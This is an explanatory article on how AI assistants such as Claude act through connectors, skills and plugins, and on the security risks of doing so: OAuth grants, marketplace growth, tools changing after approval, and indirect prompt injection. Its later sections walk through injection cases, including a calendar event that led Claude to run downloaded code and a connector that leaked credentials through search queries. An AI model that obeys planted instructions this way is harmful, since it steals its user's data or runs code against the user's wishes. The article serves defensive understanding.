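# Security of AI assistants that act through extensions: Claude and its connectors, skills and plugins

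## How do extensions turn a chat assistant into an agent that can act?

Claude is a conversational AI assistant made by the American company Anthropic. It is built on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own, the model can explain how to cancel a meeting but cannot cancel one. Extensions make such actions possible. An extension, broadly, is anything added to an assistant that gives it new tools or instructions. A tool is a single action the model can call, such as "search mail" or "delete file". An assistant is an agent when it uses tools to carry out a task rather than only replying in text. OpenAI's ChatGPT works similarly. Claude's marketplace lists more than 9,000 connectors and plugins, according to Anthropic's *Working with Claude Sheets, Whiteboards, and Interactive Connectors* (2026).

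For a while many of these tools could only read. In May 2025 Anthropic still listed as a limitation that its Gmail and Calendar links could not create or modify emails and events. Write tools, which create, change, send or delete something, arrived over the following year or so. The Microsoft 365 connector gained the ability to send email and update files in July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. In August, as Android Authority reported, Claude gained the ability to send mail from Gmail, where before it could only read and summarise. In September Anthropic began rolling out a version of Claude in which any conversation can do what Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, does. Users of that version no longer choose an agent mode before the assistant can act on a request.

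### One request, step by step

Suppose someone who has connected Google Calendar and Gmail to Claude types "move my Friday meeting and tell the client". The necessary abilities all appear in Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*: viewing and updating events, finding a time when the attendees are free, sending email. The machinery underneath is a loop, which Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out for developers. The request would go roughly like this:

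1. The application sends the model the user's message together with a list of available tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary words and a schema, which is a form specifying the inputs the tool accepts. The model never receives the program behind the tool, so it has to choose on the strength of the description.
2. The model does not know which meeting the user means. Instead of an answer it produces a structured request, consisting of the name of the calendar search tool and a date to search. Then it stops.
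3. The application reads the request, passes it to the calendar service and gets Friday's events back.
4. The application adds those events to the conversation as text and sends the whole thing to the model again: the original message, the model's request and the result.
5. The model finds one event with an outside attendee. It requests a search for a free slot, receives the result, and then requests a change to the event. By default Claude's app pauses here and asks the user to approve.
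6. Once the event has moved, the model requests an email to the attendee, and the user approves that too. When the last result has come back, the model writes an ordinary reply to the user and the loop ends.

The eight-word request led to four tool calls. The user did not give a new time, name the client or say what the email should contain. The model filled in these details, partly from what the tools returned and partly by guessing what a reasonable person would want. This ability is most of what makes an agent useful, but it also means that the user's request determines only a small part of what the agent does on the user's behalf.

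The Auto mode setting lets steps 5 and 6 run without a pause unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic says the check can miss risky actions.

According to Anthropic, the model "never runs anything on its own". Ordinary software always stands between the model's request and the action, and approval prompts and tool blocks apply at that point. The software can check which tool the model requested and with what inputs, but the reason for the request is much harder to establish. For some tools, including web search, web page fetching and code execution, Anthropic's own servers run the loop, and several rounds may pass before the developer's application receives anything.

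Step 4 creates a problem because the result of a tool call enters the same text as the user's instructions, although the user often did not write it. For example, the title of a calendar event may come from whoever sent the invitation. Indirect prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in content the assistant reads, such as an email, a web page or a shared file. The assistant then follows those instructions as if its user had given them.

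### MCP servers, local and remote

Calendars, mailboxes and customer databases have different interfaces, so connecting each one separately to each assistant would take a lot of code. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024, provides a common interface. An MCP server is a program that offers tools over this protocol. The assistant's application connects to the server, requests a list of its tools, and passes their descriptions to the model as in step 1. In Claude, a connector is a link to an outside service through an MCP server. OpenAI also uses the word "connector" for its own links.

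A remote MCP server runs on someone else's hardware and communicates with the assistant over the internet. Google, for example, operates one for each of its Workspace products. When a user adds a remote server to Claude, the connection starts from Anthropic's cloud and not from the user's device, even in the desktop app, according to Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP*. A company that monitors the traffic leaving its laptops will therefore not see the connection between Claude and the outside service.

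A local MCP server runs on the user's own computer. In the official Model Context Protocol tutorial, a local server lets Claude create documents, organise folders and search the file system, with the user's permission for each action. That permission covers Claude's requests to the server but not the server's own actions, because the server is an ordinary program. Pluto Security points out that a local server inherits the user's file permissions, network access and environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and keys. The company publishes risk ratings of Claude connectors, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

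Pluto's rule of thumb is to judge an extension whose code runs on your machine like any other software you install, and one that runs on someone else's machine like a cloud service you are letting into your account. The rule seems right, whatever Pluto's interest in it. The operator of a remote extension receives everything Claude sends to it and writes what Claude gets back.

### Why the assistant acts with its user's authority

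Users usually give Claude access to a cloud account through OAuth, a standard for giving one application permission to act in a user's account at another. When the user clicks "Connect" in Claude, the service's own sign-in page opens (Google's in our example), so Claude never sees the password. Google then asks whether to allow the requested permissions. If the user agrees, Google issues a token, a long string that works as a key, and treats any request carrying it as coming from that user.

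The permission is an OAuth grant made up of named scopes. One scope might cover reading mail and another sending it. Anthropic advises users to limit scopes where they can and to refuse any that look unnecessary, but in practice the choice can be coarse. Anthropic tells connector developers that sign-in happens once per server, not per tool, though a server's developer can add finer limits behind that sign-in. Someone who connects Gmail only to search old messages still gets a Google screen that mentions permission to send.

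So two separate limits apply to the email in step 6. Google enforces the scope, and without permission to send, the call fails no matter what Claude does. Claude's app enforces the approval prompt, and switching it off doesn't change the scope.

A grant also remains in effect after the conversation in which the user gave it. According to Anthropic, users can withdraw it by disconnecting the connector in Claude or in the outside service's security settings. Disconnecting in Claude removes the tokens from Anthropic's systems, but tokens at the service's identity provider stay valid until they expire, according to Anthropic's answers to connector developers. Using the service's own settings therefore seems safer for someone who has stopped trusting a connector.

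Within its scopes, a connector can reach what its user can reach. Anthropic says a connector inherits each person's permissions, so Claude cannot use it to open a file that the employee cannot open in the source system. This stops people from using Claude to read a colleague's private folder, but many people's own permissions are broad. An office worker's account may give access to years of correspondence and thousands of shared files, though Claude needs almost none of them to move one meeting. Organisation owners can narrow this access by marking individual tools as always allowed, subject to approval or blocked, and these settings never grant more than the source system permits.

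Shared credentials are the exception to permission inheritance. Some custom connectors use a single fixed key for everybody, so every user gets that key's access, whatever their own permissions in the source system. Organisations can also remove the individual sign-in while keeping individual permissions. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes how administrators can authorise a connector once, so that employees find it connected at their first login. Many of those employees presumably never read a consent screen.

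### Connectors, skills, plugins and the rest

A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that the assistant loads when a task needs it. Skills supply know-how, while connectors supply access. Anthropic's *Extending Claude’s capabilities with skills and MCP servers* compares MCP to the aisles of a hardware store and skills to the employee who knows which glue will mend the cabinet. The skill format is an open standard, so other companies' assistants can use the same folders.

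Plugins bundle the other kinds of extension into one installable package. Anthropic's *Cowork and plugins for teams across the enterprise* (2026) lists the parts as skills, commands and connectors. A package can be large, like the Salesforce plugin of September 2026, which came with 37 sales skills. According to Pluto Security, plugins for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can also contain hooks (shell commands that run automatically at certain events), background processes and arbitrary executable programs, and a single install command activates all of them.

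Desktop extensions are local MCP servers packaged for easy installation. Anthropic's *Deploying enterprise-grade MCP servers with desktop extensions* says they work within the user's "existing authenticated context", so they can use the access the user already has on the corporate network.

Unlike these extensions, Claude in Chrome needs no tools from the outside service, because it uses the website. Anthropic says it can see the page, read, click, type, navigate and fill in forms. On a site where the user has already logged in, it acts through the user's own browser and session, without a narrower OAuth scope to restrict it. Instead, permissions for each site and administrators' lists of allowed and blocked sites limit what it can do, and Anthropic specifies a set of actions for which Claude always needs explicit permission.

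| Kind | What it contains | Where it runs | Whose permissions it uses | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connector (remote) | Tools from an MCP server | On the operator's servers, which Claude contacts from Anthropic's cloud | The user's at that service, within the OAuth scopes, or those of a shared key | Whatever the write tools cover: events, mail, files, records |
| Skill | Instructions, often with scripts and reference files | In a cloud container, or on the user's computer under Claude Code | Those of the environment, plus any tools Claude already has | Files in the container, or on a laptop most things the user can change |
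| Plugin | Skills, commands and connectors; in Claude Code also hooks and programs | Wherever each part runs | Those of all its parts together | Everything its parts can change |
| Desktop extension | A packaged local MCP server | On the user's computer | The user's, including existing access to internal systems | Local files, programs and internal systems, depending on its tools |
| Claude in Chrome | A browser extension | In the user's browser | The user's, on permitted sites | Much of what the user could change on those sites by hand |

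### The same skill in a container and on a laptop

Skills differ from the other rows in that table because their risk depends so heavily on where someone uses them. The way a skill loads helps explain why. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* describes three stages. At startup, the model receives only each skill's name and description, about 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). If a request matches the description, Claude opens the main instruction file, which is usually under 5,000 tokens. Claude loads other files only when the task needs them. When a skill includes a script, Claude runs it and receives the output, but the script's code never enters the model's context. This saves a lot of space but also means that Claude can run a program it has not read.

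What the program can then do depends on the machine it runs on. On Anthropic's developer platform, skills run in a container (a sealed-off environment on a server), where they cannot access the network or install more software. On claude.ai, they may have full, partial or no network access, depending on user and administrator settings. Under Claude Code, a skill has the same network access as any other program on the user's computer and, according to Pluto Security, the same access to local files as the user.

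If a skill contains a script that collects files and tries to send them elsewhere, the harm it can do depends on where it runs. In the developer platform's container, it finds only the few documents the developer supplied for the job and has no network access to send them. On a developer's laptop, the same unmodified script may have access to source code, customer data, credentials for other systems and an open internet connection.

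The risk on a laptop is greater because a skill's author can list tools under the heading "allowed-tools". According to Pluto Security, Claude Code approves the listed tools automatically while the skill runs, so the user loses the chance to refuse them, even though the heading suggests a restriction.

Pluto also argues that a malicious skill in the container can damage only that container and the data in it. This is true of the skill's scripts but not of its instructions, which go into the model's context. Anthropic warns that a malicious skill can direct Claude to invoke tools in ways that do not match the skill's stated purpose. If the developer has also given Claude a tool that sends email, the container does not stop Claude from calling it. Anthropic advises using only skills that you wrote yourself or got from Anthropic, and reviewing every file in the folder of any other skill as if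 installing software.

### What November 2026 added

Two releases in November 2026 made these kinds of extension harder to tell apart. The first, on 10 November, updated interactive connectors. Anthropic's *Your favorite work tools are now interactive connectors inside Claude* (2026) had introduced these in January as panels inside the chat where a user could, for example, update a project timeline or edit a Slack message before sending it. The November version lets partner companies embed their applications in Claude. *Claude arbeitet jetzt direkt in Asana und Canva* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Confluence and Notion open as full editors under the user's own account, and that changes appear in the tool as Claude makes them.

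Users are better off watching the edits happen than reading a summary afterwards. Anthropic's *Use interactive connectors in Claude* adds that the embedded views use the permissions the user gave when connecting the tool, run in sandboxed frames, and do not allow purchases. But some users gave their permissions when the connector did less. Cornelißen notes that users who had already allowed all of a connector's tools receive the new functions automatically, and that those who had permanently allowed its actions get no confirmation prompt when Claude rewrites a project plan. Cornelißen also looked in Anthropic's documentation but found no statement of what information an embedded application receives about the surrounding conversation.

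The second release, Skills over MCP, came on 24 November. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced it as a public beta that lets a server publish skills alongside its tools. Until then, a user, a colleague or an administrator added each skill. Technically the change is small. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now looks after MCP, explains that the server offers the skill's files as read-only resources, a type of content the protocol already had, so MCP needs no built-in concept of a skill. Shopify uses the feature to guide Claude through designing and updating a merchant's whole online store, and Carta plans to use it for drafting and issuing company shares from an uploaded document.

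Users don't have to install the skills separately, and the skills update whenever the server does. The feature is on by default for Claude's individual paid plans (Pro, Max and Ultra). Team plans get it once an administrator switches it on, and Enterprise plans do not have it yet. One connection gives Claude both access to a service and that service's directions for using it, and the operator can revise the directions at any time. The directions can also vary between users, since Anthropic says that a skill can be a playbook tailored to a particular account or organisation. A security team that reads the skill through a test account may therefore see a different text from the one its colleagues' assistants will follow.

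## How large are the marketplaces, and what changes after an extension is approved?

Operators could change remote connectors long before they could ship skills with them. A remote connector's tools sit on the operator's server, so the operator can add a tool, reword its description or extend what it does, and users receive the change without doing anything. A security team could perhaps keep up with fifty connectors from well-known companies by reading release notes, but Claude's marketplace is now far larger than that.

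### From ChatGPT plugins to a developer portal

OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023 and withdrew them the following year. MCP followed in November 2024, but it gave users no catalogue of servers. Anthropic opened one on 14 July 2025, according to The Hans India's *Anthropic Introduces Comprehensive Directory for Claude Connector Tools*. Only paying customers could use remote connectors, but anyone could use local ones. Anthropic said at the time that it wanted the directory to showcase the best servers. Developers filled in a form, and Anthropic contacted them if it thought their server would be a good fit.

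Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and added a directory of skills built by partner companies in December. OpenAI also opened ChatGPT to apps from outside developers and listed the ones it approved in a directory inside the product, as Digital Watch's *ChatGPT expands with a new app directory from OpenAI* describes. In February 2026 Anthropic added private plugin marketplaces, where a company's administrators can distribute plugins to their staff and install some of them automatically. Public counts presumably exclude the plugins in these private marketplaces.

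The name "Claude Marketplace" first appeared in March 2026, for a marketplace open only to applications powered by Claude (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It therefore sold finished software, not connectors. By late October, the name also covered connectors, plugins and consulting firms for hire.

The developer portal opened on 25 September. *Anthropic abre el portal de plugins para Claude* (Blanco, 2026) describes two routes into the directory: a developer can submit a single connector that points to a remote server, or a plugin kept in a repository on GitHub, the code-hosting site. In July, Anthropic's *Connectors directory* still limited submissions to organisations on Team and Enterprise plans, but Anthropic now accepts them from anyone on a paid plan. The directory set out to show the best servers, but it is now closer to an open catalogue. When a developer submits a server, Anthropic scans it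 automatically and by default lists it as "Community", meaning that Anthropic has not reviewed it in depth. An automated assessment then picks out some of the most useful servers for a closer review, which can earn them the label "Verified".

Claude can suggest any connector in Anthropic's directory during a chat when it seems relevant, so users may come across connectors without looking for them. Claude does not suggest servers from the open MCP Registry, a separate catalogue that has also been growing, but users can still add one by entering its address.

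### How many extensions are there?

Anthropic's *Claude Marketplace* advertised "Over 2,000 connectors and plugins" in late October 2026. A few days later, Anthropic's *Connectors and plugins* showed 1,050 connectors and 528 plugins, or 1,578 in all. Anthropic does not explain the difference. The other 400 or so might be skills, or plugins that it lists elsewhere.

Two outside counts of connectors cover the first half of 2026. DirJournal's *The Claude Connectors List, Organized by People Who Build Directories (2026)* gives a total for one day in June, and PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracks the numbers over several weeks. PromptArmor sells connector monitoring, so it benefits if companies worry about how fast connectors change.

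| When (2026) | Count | Items counted | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | About 50 | Entries in Claude's directory | DirJournal |
| May | 428 | Claude connectors | PromptArmor |
| 19 June | 369 | Entries in Claude's directory | DirJournal |
| End of June | 535 | Claude connectors | PromptArmor |
| 28 July | Over 950 | MCP servers in Claude's directory | Anthropic |
| Late October | Over 2,000 | Connectors and plugins | Anthropic |
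| Start of November | 1,578 | Connectors and plugins | Anthropic |
| Since then | Over 9,000 | Connectors and plugins | Anthropic |

The directory has grown a lot, but these figures don't give a reliable growth rate. DirJournal's figure for June is lower than PromptArmor's for May. The last jump, from about 2,000 to more than 9,000, seems too large for a few weeks of ordinary growth. Listing Community connectors by default may explain part of it, and Anthropic may also have started counting more kinds of items.

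The gap between 535 connectors at the end of June and over 950 four weeks later is also hard to explain. Claude's directory gained 107 connectors during PromptArmor's study, and at that pace it would have reached roughly 600 by 28 July. A burst of new listings could account for the rest, but the two companies may also have counted different things. Anthropic's number covers all MCP servers in the directory, which in July included both Verified and Community connectors. PromptArmor may have left out some of the Community connectors, or the local servers that the directory has included since it opened.

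PromptArmor's averages suggest that its data on Claude connectors is incomplete. It reports 7,750 Claude tools at the end of June and an average of 15.38 tools per connector, which implies 504 connectors instead of 535. The same calculation for ChatGPT gives the full number. Perhaps PromptArmor could not read the tool lists of about thirty Claude connectors. If so, it may have missed other connectors completely.

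None of these figures measures use. VentureBeat noted in March that, three months after ChatGPT's apps launched, it was still unclear how many people used them, particularly in companies. Anthropic does say that millions of people use the servers in Claude's directory every day. It also reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the software libraries for building with MCP, four times the number at the start of the year. But automated systems download the same library repeatedly, so that number mostly reflects developer activity.

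### Six weeks of changes

From mid-May to the end of June 2026, PromptArmor monitored 2,517 connectors for Claude and ChatGPT for changes to their tools, the tools' descriptions and inputs, OAuth scopes and network addresses. Change in an extension's tools, permissions or instructions after someone has approved it is called drift. PromptArmor found at least one change in 931 of the connectors, or 37%.

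Most often, developers added tools to connectors that were already live (1,686 in total). They also rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions, and a new description can change which tools the model picks. They changed the inputs that another 664 tools accept. In PromptArmor's example, a tool that used to take an email address might now also take a name, postal address and phone number.

Twenty-one read-only connectors gained write tools, sixteen on ChatGPT and five on Claude. They make up under 1% of the connectors in the study, but this is the change a cautious company would most want to know about, because companies often approve connectors on the grounds that they can only read. Some of the new tools could send messages to people outside the company.

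Over the six weeks of the study, the connector for Dropbox, the file storage service, grew from 8 tools to 24. The number that could write rose from 3 to 10, and four tools were labeled "destructive", where none had been before. The connector had also begun to put its own instructions into the model's context. A company that reviewed it in mid-May would have examined at most a third of the tools it had by July. PromptArmor does not say which assistant this connector belonged to, but the "destructive" label comes from OpenAI, so it was probably ChatGPT's. On Claude, the connector for the online whiteboard Miro went from 5 tools to 31, and from 1 write tool to 15.

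PromptArmor's title makes the drift sound faster than it is for any one user, because its rate of one change every nine minutes covers all 2,517 connectors together. A single connector averages about one change every sixteen days, and this average is also misleading because most connectors did not change at all. Eighteen companies account for about 1,900 changes, more than a quarter of the roughly 6,700 that the title implies. Datadog, which makes monitoring software, alone had 310.

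On the other hand, the 37% figure is probably too low for a connector that someone uses for the whole six weeks. PromptArmor describes the 2,517 connectors as already live, but its own counts for the start of the period add up to only 1,442 (1,014 for ChatGPT and 428 for Claude), so more than a thousand must have joined later. The total therefore includes connectors that had less time to change. One added in the last week of June would have had only a few days.

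The six weeks may also have been unusually busy. During the study, ChatGPT added a field that lets a connector write instructions into the model's context, and 283 connectors were using it by the end of June. PromptArmor says most of them use it to help the assistant work better with their tools. A more concerning example it gives is the connector from a company called Aleph, which tells the assistant to submit feedback whenever a tool returns poor results. That feedback could include sensitive data the user was working with.

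### Why Claude's write tools multiplied while their share held steady

PromptArmor reports that the share of Claude tools that can write barely moved, from 28.0% to 27.3%. It also reports 460 more write tools. Both are right, because the total grew:

- In late May, 28.0% of 5,905 tools could write, which is about 1,653.
- At the end of June, 27.3% of 7,750 tools could write, which is about 2,116.
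- The difference is about 463, or a rise of 28% in under six weeks.

Claude's directory gained 1,845 tools, about a quarter of which could write. Before that, 28% of its tools could write, so the number of such tools rose while their share fell slightly.

For judging whether Claude's connectors are becoming riskier, the number seems more useful than the share. A security team has to review actions one by one, and adding three search tools doesn't make a new tool that deletes files any safer. But most of the 460 probably don't count as drift. If the 107 new connectors had an average number of tools, they account for about 1,600 of the 1,845, and a new connector can't do anything in a user's account until that user connects it. So the number measures how much Claude can do across the whole directory, and only a small part of the rise probably reached people through connectors they already used.

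ChatGPT's catalogue changed more. It grew from 1,014 connectors to 1,933, and the number of tools nearly tripled. The share of tools that could write rose from 27.6% to 31.5%, so the number of write tools more than tripled.

### Why approval does not freeze a remote tool

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, distinguishes between local and remote tools. Someone who installs a tool on their own machine can read its code and pin the version, which means keeping that exact copy until they choose to replace it. A remote tool can change at any time after it is approved, so the original approval may no longer apply.

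A user has no copy of a remote server to pin to one version, and Claude works with whatever list of tools the server returns. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* described an MCP server as "a live API" and said there was "no scheduled re-review". Developers could add or remove tools without resubmitting anything, and Claude would pick up the new tools the next time it connected.

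This does not fit well with Anthropic's statement in May that its directory handles remote changes through "ongoing review". Anthropic may have meant monitoring and spot checks, though whether repeated audits catch drift is a separate question. Its current instructions still let developers change a server's tools without resubmitting. A human reviewer must approve changes to the tool names shown in the directory, but not changes to the tools themselves, so the public list can fall behind.

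An operator can also change the program behind a remote tool without changing the name, description or inputs that Claude and PromptArmor can see. The program might start keeping a copy of each request or returning different results. PromptArmor's method would miss this, so its figures are a minimum.

Plugins get more checks. When a developer publishes new code for a listed plugin, Anthropic repeats its validation and security scan, and the directory keeps serving the old version until the new one passes and goes live. By default a reviewer publishes each version, but Anthropic can let later versions that pass go live automatically. These checks cover the plugin's files, but many plugins also connect to a remote server. Context7, one of the most popular plugins in Claude's marketplace, fetches up-to-date programming documentation from a server that its maker hosts, so its behaviour could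 change from one day to the next even if the user's copy stays the same.

Local tools in general have the same weakness. A tool is pinned only if it does not update itself or get its instructions from somewhere else, and many users cannot check either condition.

PromptArmor counted 50 connectors that moved to new network addresses. Anthropic says that a Claude user who connected before such a move stays on the old address, and the connector then appears under "Custom", the label for connectors that Anthropic has not reviewed. To switch to the new address, the user has to remove the connector, add it again and sign in. Two colleagues who think they have the same connector may therefore be using different servers.

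OAuth scopes limit drift only when a new tool needs a permission the user hasn't granted, in which case the tool fails. PromptArmor counted 1,686 new tools but only 86 new scopes, and three connectors (Slack, Brex and Dropbox) appear to account for 57 of those scopes. One scope can cover several tools, but most new tools still seem to have relied on permissions the connector already had. A connector that asks for broad access at the start can add write tools later without sending users back to a consent screen. PromptArmor says that drift rarely comes with notice or a request for fresh consent.

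### The case for letting extensions change

Most of the additions look like features that users want. Miro's new tools create boards, documents, tables and diagrams, and a whiteboard connector would be of little use without them. Slack's new tools create channels and edit messages. Developers would be right to complain if each customer had to approve an extension again for every improvement. Wheelhouse, which makes pricing software for short-term rentals, treats an outdated connection as a problem and publishes instructions for customers whose Claude connector has not picked up its latest tools.

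Changes after approval can also improve security. An operator that finds a flaw in a remote server can fix it for every user at once, while people with a pinned local copy keep the flaw until they update. A rewritten description may stop the model from picking the wrong tool. PromptArmor recorded thousands of changes and does not report that any of them was an attack.

All this is a good argument against freezing connectors, but it doesn't show that an old approval should cover new powers. Suppose a law firm lets its staff connect a document service because the connector can only search. The service then adds a tool for deleting files, which most of its customers are glad to have. The firm's assistant could now delete a client's documents by mistake, a risk the firm never agreed to. The developer has done nothing wrong, and the firm may not learn about the new tool until files go missing.

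OpenAI lets administrators treat the two kinds of change differently. For many ChatGPT apps, they can accept all new actions, accept only new read actions, or turn new actions off, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*. Accepting only new read actions would have suited the law firm well, although that setting isn't available for some apps. In Claude Enterprise, an administrator can choose one permission level for a whole connector instead of setting each tool separately, according to Anthropic's *Set up role-based permissions on Enterprise plans*. This is quicker, but the level applies to every tool on the connector, presumably including tools added later.

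Developers and vendors can also design a change so that it waits for approval. When the Microsoft 365 connector gained write tools in July 2026, Anthropic announced them in its release notes. Employees could use them only after a Microsoft administrator at their company had consented to the wider permissions and a Claude administrator had then switched the tools on. Until then, searching and reading worked as before.

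## How can something the assistant reads make it act against its user?

An extension that has not changed since the user approved it can still cause harm, because it keeps bringing in new text. A company may have checked every tool in its calendar connector, but the connector can later fetch an invitation from a stranger. If the invitation contains instructions, the assistant may carry them out with any other tools the user has connected.

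### One stream of text

As the Friday meeting example showed, tool results reach the model in the same text as the user's request, and the model only predicts what comes next. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* contrasts this with an older problem in databases. Its author is David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes the piece without a surname.

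David C thinks that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection was, because a language model has no separate slot for text that it will never treat as a command. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In the 1990s attackers found that they could type a command into a web form that expected, say, a name, and the database would run it. Developers eventually got this under control with parameterised queries, which put the visitor's entry in a slot that the database never treats as a command.

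The programmer Simon Willison named "prompt injection" after SQL injection because both mix trusted and untrusted text. David C objects to the comparison because developers who know SQL injection may expect a similar fix, but he and Willison hold similar views of the problem itself. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that nobody knows how to prevent the attack with complete reliability. Gavish (2026) says much the same on behalf of Google's security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*.

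Developers can lower the attack's success rate, which the next section covers, by marking outside text as data, training the model to give it less weight, or scanning it for suspicious phrases. However, David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

Users often want the assistant to follow instructions in an email, so telling the model to ignore them all wouldn't work either. Someone who opens a message from their manager and types "please deal with this" is asking the assistant to do what the message says. The model has to work out whose instructions to follow from text that an attacker may have written.

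### The confused deputy

An assistant in this position is what security engineers have long called a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using authority they lack themselves. For example, a stranger who cannot log in to an office worker's Gmail account can still send that worker an email. If the assistant follows instructions in the email, its next request to Google carries the worker's own token, and Google accepts the request if it stays within the granted scopes.

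Permission inheritance gives little protection here, because the attacker wants precisely what the user can do.

Programmers can usually fix a classic confused deputy by making it check whom it is acting for. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they cannot make that check reliably. He advises developers to plan as if an attacker could use the model's tools directly. If that would be unacceptable, the task may not suit a language model.

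David C also recommends a rule that came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. The rule is that while a model is processing text from some party, it should have only that party's privileges. An assistant reading mail from strangers would then have no access to sensitive tools, because strangers shouldn't have that access.

The rule is sound, but it would prevent much of what people want from an assistant. To move the Friday meeting in the earlier example, Claude has to read an event that the client may have written, then change the calendar and send an email. Under a strict version of the rule, it would lose the tools for both actions as soon as it opened the event. Products like Claude let the assistant keep its tools and rely on other protections, such as asking the user.

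### Three conditions for stealing data

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a simpler test that users can apply themselves. An attacker can steal data through an agent when the agent has all three of the following:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control;
- a way to communicate with the outside world that could carry the data away.

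The third condition is easier to meet than it looks. An email tool meets it, but so does any action that makes a web request, such as loading an image. Even a link the assistant shows the user can carry stolen information in its address, and the attacker receives it when the user clicks.

Suppose an employee gives Claude read-only access to the company's contract archive through a connector. Nothing in the archive comes from outside the company, and the connector can't send anything. The employee then adds a tool that reads web pages but can't access company data, and a messaging connector to keep clients informed. A reviewer who looked at each one separately might reasonably approve all three. But together they allow Claude to follow instructions on a web page to find a contract and send it to someone.

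A single connector can also meet all the conditions. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public bug reports that anyone can file, open the user's private code, and publish changes where outsiders could see them.

When researchers find such a combination inside one product, the vendor usually fixes it quickly by blocking the route through which data could leave. Willison points out that vendors can't do this for combinations that users assemble themselves, and MCP encourages people to mix tools from different sources. He advises users to avoid having all three conditions at once. This is hard with an email connector, because a mailbox contains both private data and text from strangers, and most people want to send replies through it.

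Limiting connectors to reading does not necessarily remove the third condition. Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data* describes a 2025 test of ChatGPT by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. At the time, OpenAI required custom connectors for its research mode to offer only two tools, search and fetch. Rehberger built a connector that met this requirement and selected it along with Linear, a service for tracking software work. He then asked ChatGPT for a table of open issues.

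ChatGPT used information from Linear in its searches of Rehberger's server. One query combined the name of a live service with its credentials, which ChatGPT had found in separate Linear tickets. Rehberger had planted instructions to make this more likely, but whoever runs a search service can see the queries, so some data could leak without an attacker. An old test injection that he had forgotten in one of the tickets also made ChatGPT start looking for a Slack tool to post a message. OpenAI may have changed the details since then, but any assistant that can use one source's data to query another has the same problem.

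### Counting the combinations

The three conditions concern data theft. An attacker who wants to delete files, change a bank account number in an invoice or run a program needs only an assistant that reads outside text and has one suitable tool, because no data has to be sent out.

A careful reviewer would have to consider each pairing of a connector that brings in outside text with a tool that can send or change things. An assistant with *r* such connectors and *w* such tools has *r* × *w* pairs. Three connectors and four tools make 12 pairs, and adding one of each raises the total to 20.

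The user has added two things and the reviewer has eight new pairs to consider. The new connector pairs with each of the four old tools, the new tool pairs with each of the three old connectors, and the two newcomers pair with each other. In general:

(*r* + 1)(*w* + 1) = *rw* + *r* + *w* + 1

The same connector can count towards both *r* and *w*. Gmail counts towards *r* because it brings in strangers' mail, and towards *w* because it has a tool for sending mail. Given Rehberger's test, *w* should probably also include any search tool that sends its queries to an operator the user doesn't fully trust.

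Drift raises the number of pairs without any action by the user. The Dropbox connector described earlier went from 3 write tools to 10 in six weeks. For someone with four connectors that bring in outside text, that change would raise the number of pairs involving Dropbox from 12 to 40. Blocking tools reduces the number of pairs; in the 4 × 5 case, blocking one write tool removes four.

The count measures how much there is to review, but it is a poor measure of danger. A web page that gets Claude to rename a calendar event is a nuisance, while an email that gets it to run a program could be a disaster, yet each counts as one pair. The count also leaves out attacks that take several steps. For example, planted text might cause the assistant to write something into a shared document, which it might read and act on a week later.

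### The calendar event that ran a program

*Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, by the browser security firm LayerX, describes a case from February 2026 that needed only the Google Calendar connector and Desktop Commander, a desktop extension that can run commands on the user's computer. LayerX's researchers created a calendar event whose description contained undisguised instructions to download some code and run it. They then asked Claude, in vague terms, to check the latest events and take care of things. Claude read the instructions and used Desktop Commander to follow them. The code ran with the full privileges of the user's account because desktop extensions have no sandbox.

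LayerX said the flaw affected more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions. It rated the flaw's severity 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for software flaws. It advised against using MCP connectors on systems where security matters, and reported that Anthropic had decided not to fix the problem.

Anthropic declined to fix the flaw, saying it "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. The company described local MCP servers as development tools that users choose, configure and give permissions to. A spokesperson said that an affected user must have installed these tools on purpose and allowed them to run without prompts. Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Anthropic Claude Extensions Can Lead to RCE in Google Calendar* reports Anthropic's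 statement that the user's configuration choices and the computer's existing security controls define the security boundary.

Anthropic has the stronger argument on severity. LayerX's own researcher, Roy Paz, assigned the score of 10. Geordie AI's *Claude Desktop Extensions RCE Vulnerability* suggests 7.6 to 8.0, which is still serious. Geordie AI also sells security for AI agents, so it had no obvious reason to play the flaw down. It compares the flaw with Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw that did score 10 and let an attacker take over a server just by sending it a request. LayerX's attack requires the user to connect the calendar, install a second tool that can run code, give both of them permissions, and then ask Claude to act on what it finds. LayerX calls the attack "zero-click", which is accurate only in that the user types the request instead of clicking.

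Only users who had a calendar or mailbox connected alongside a tool that runs code would be exposed to this attack, and LayerX doesn't say how many of the 10,000 users did.

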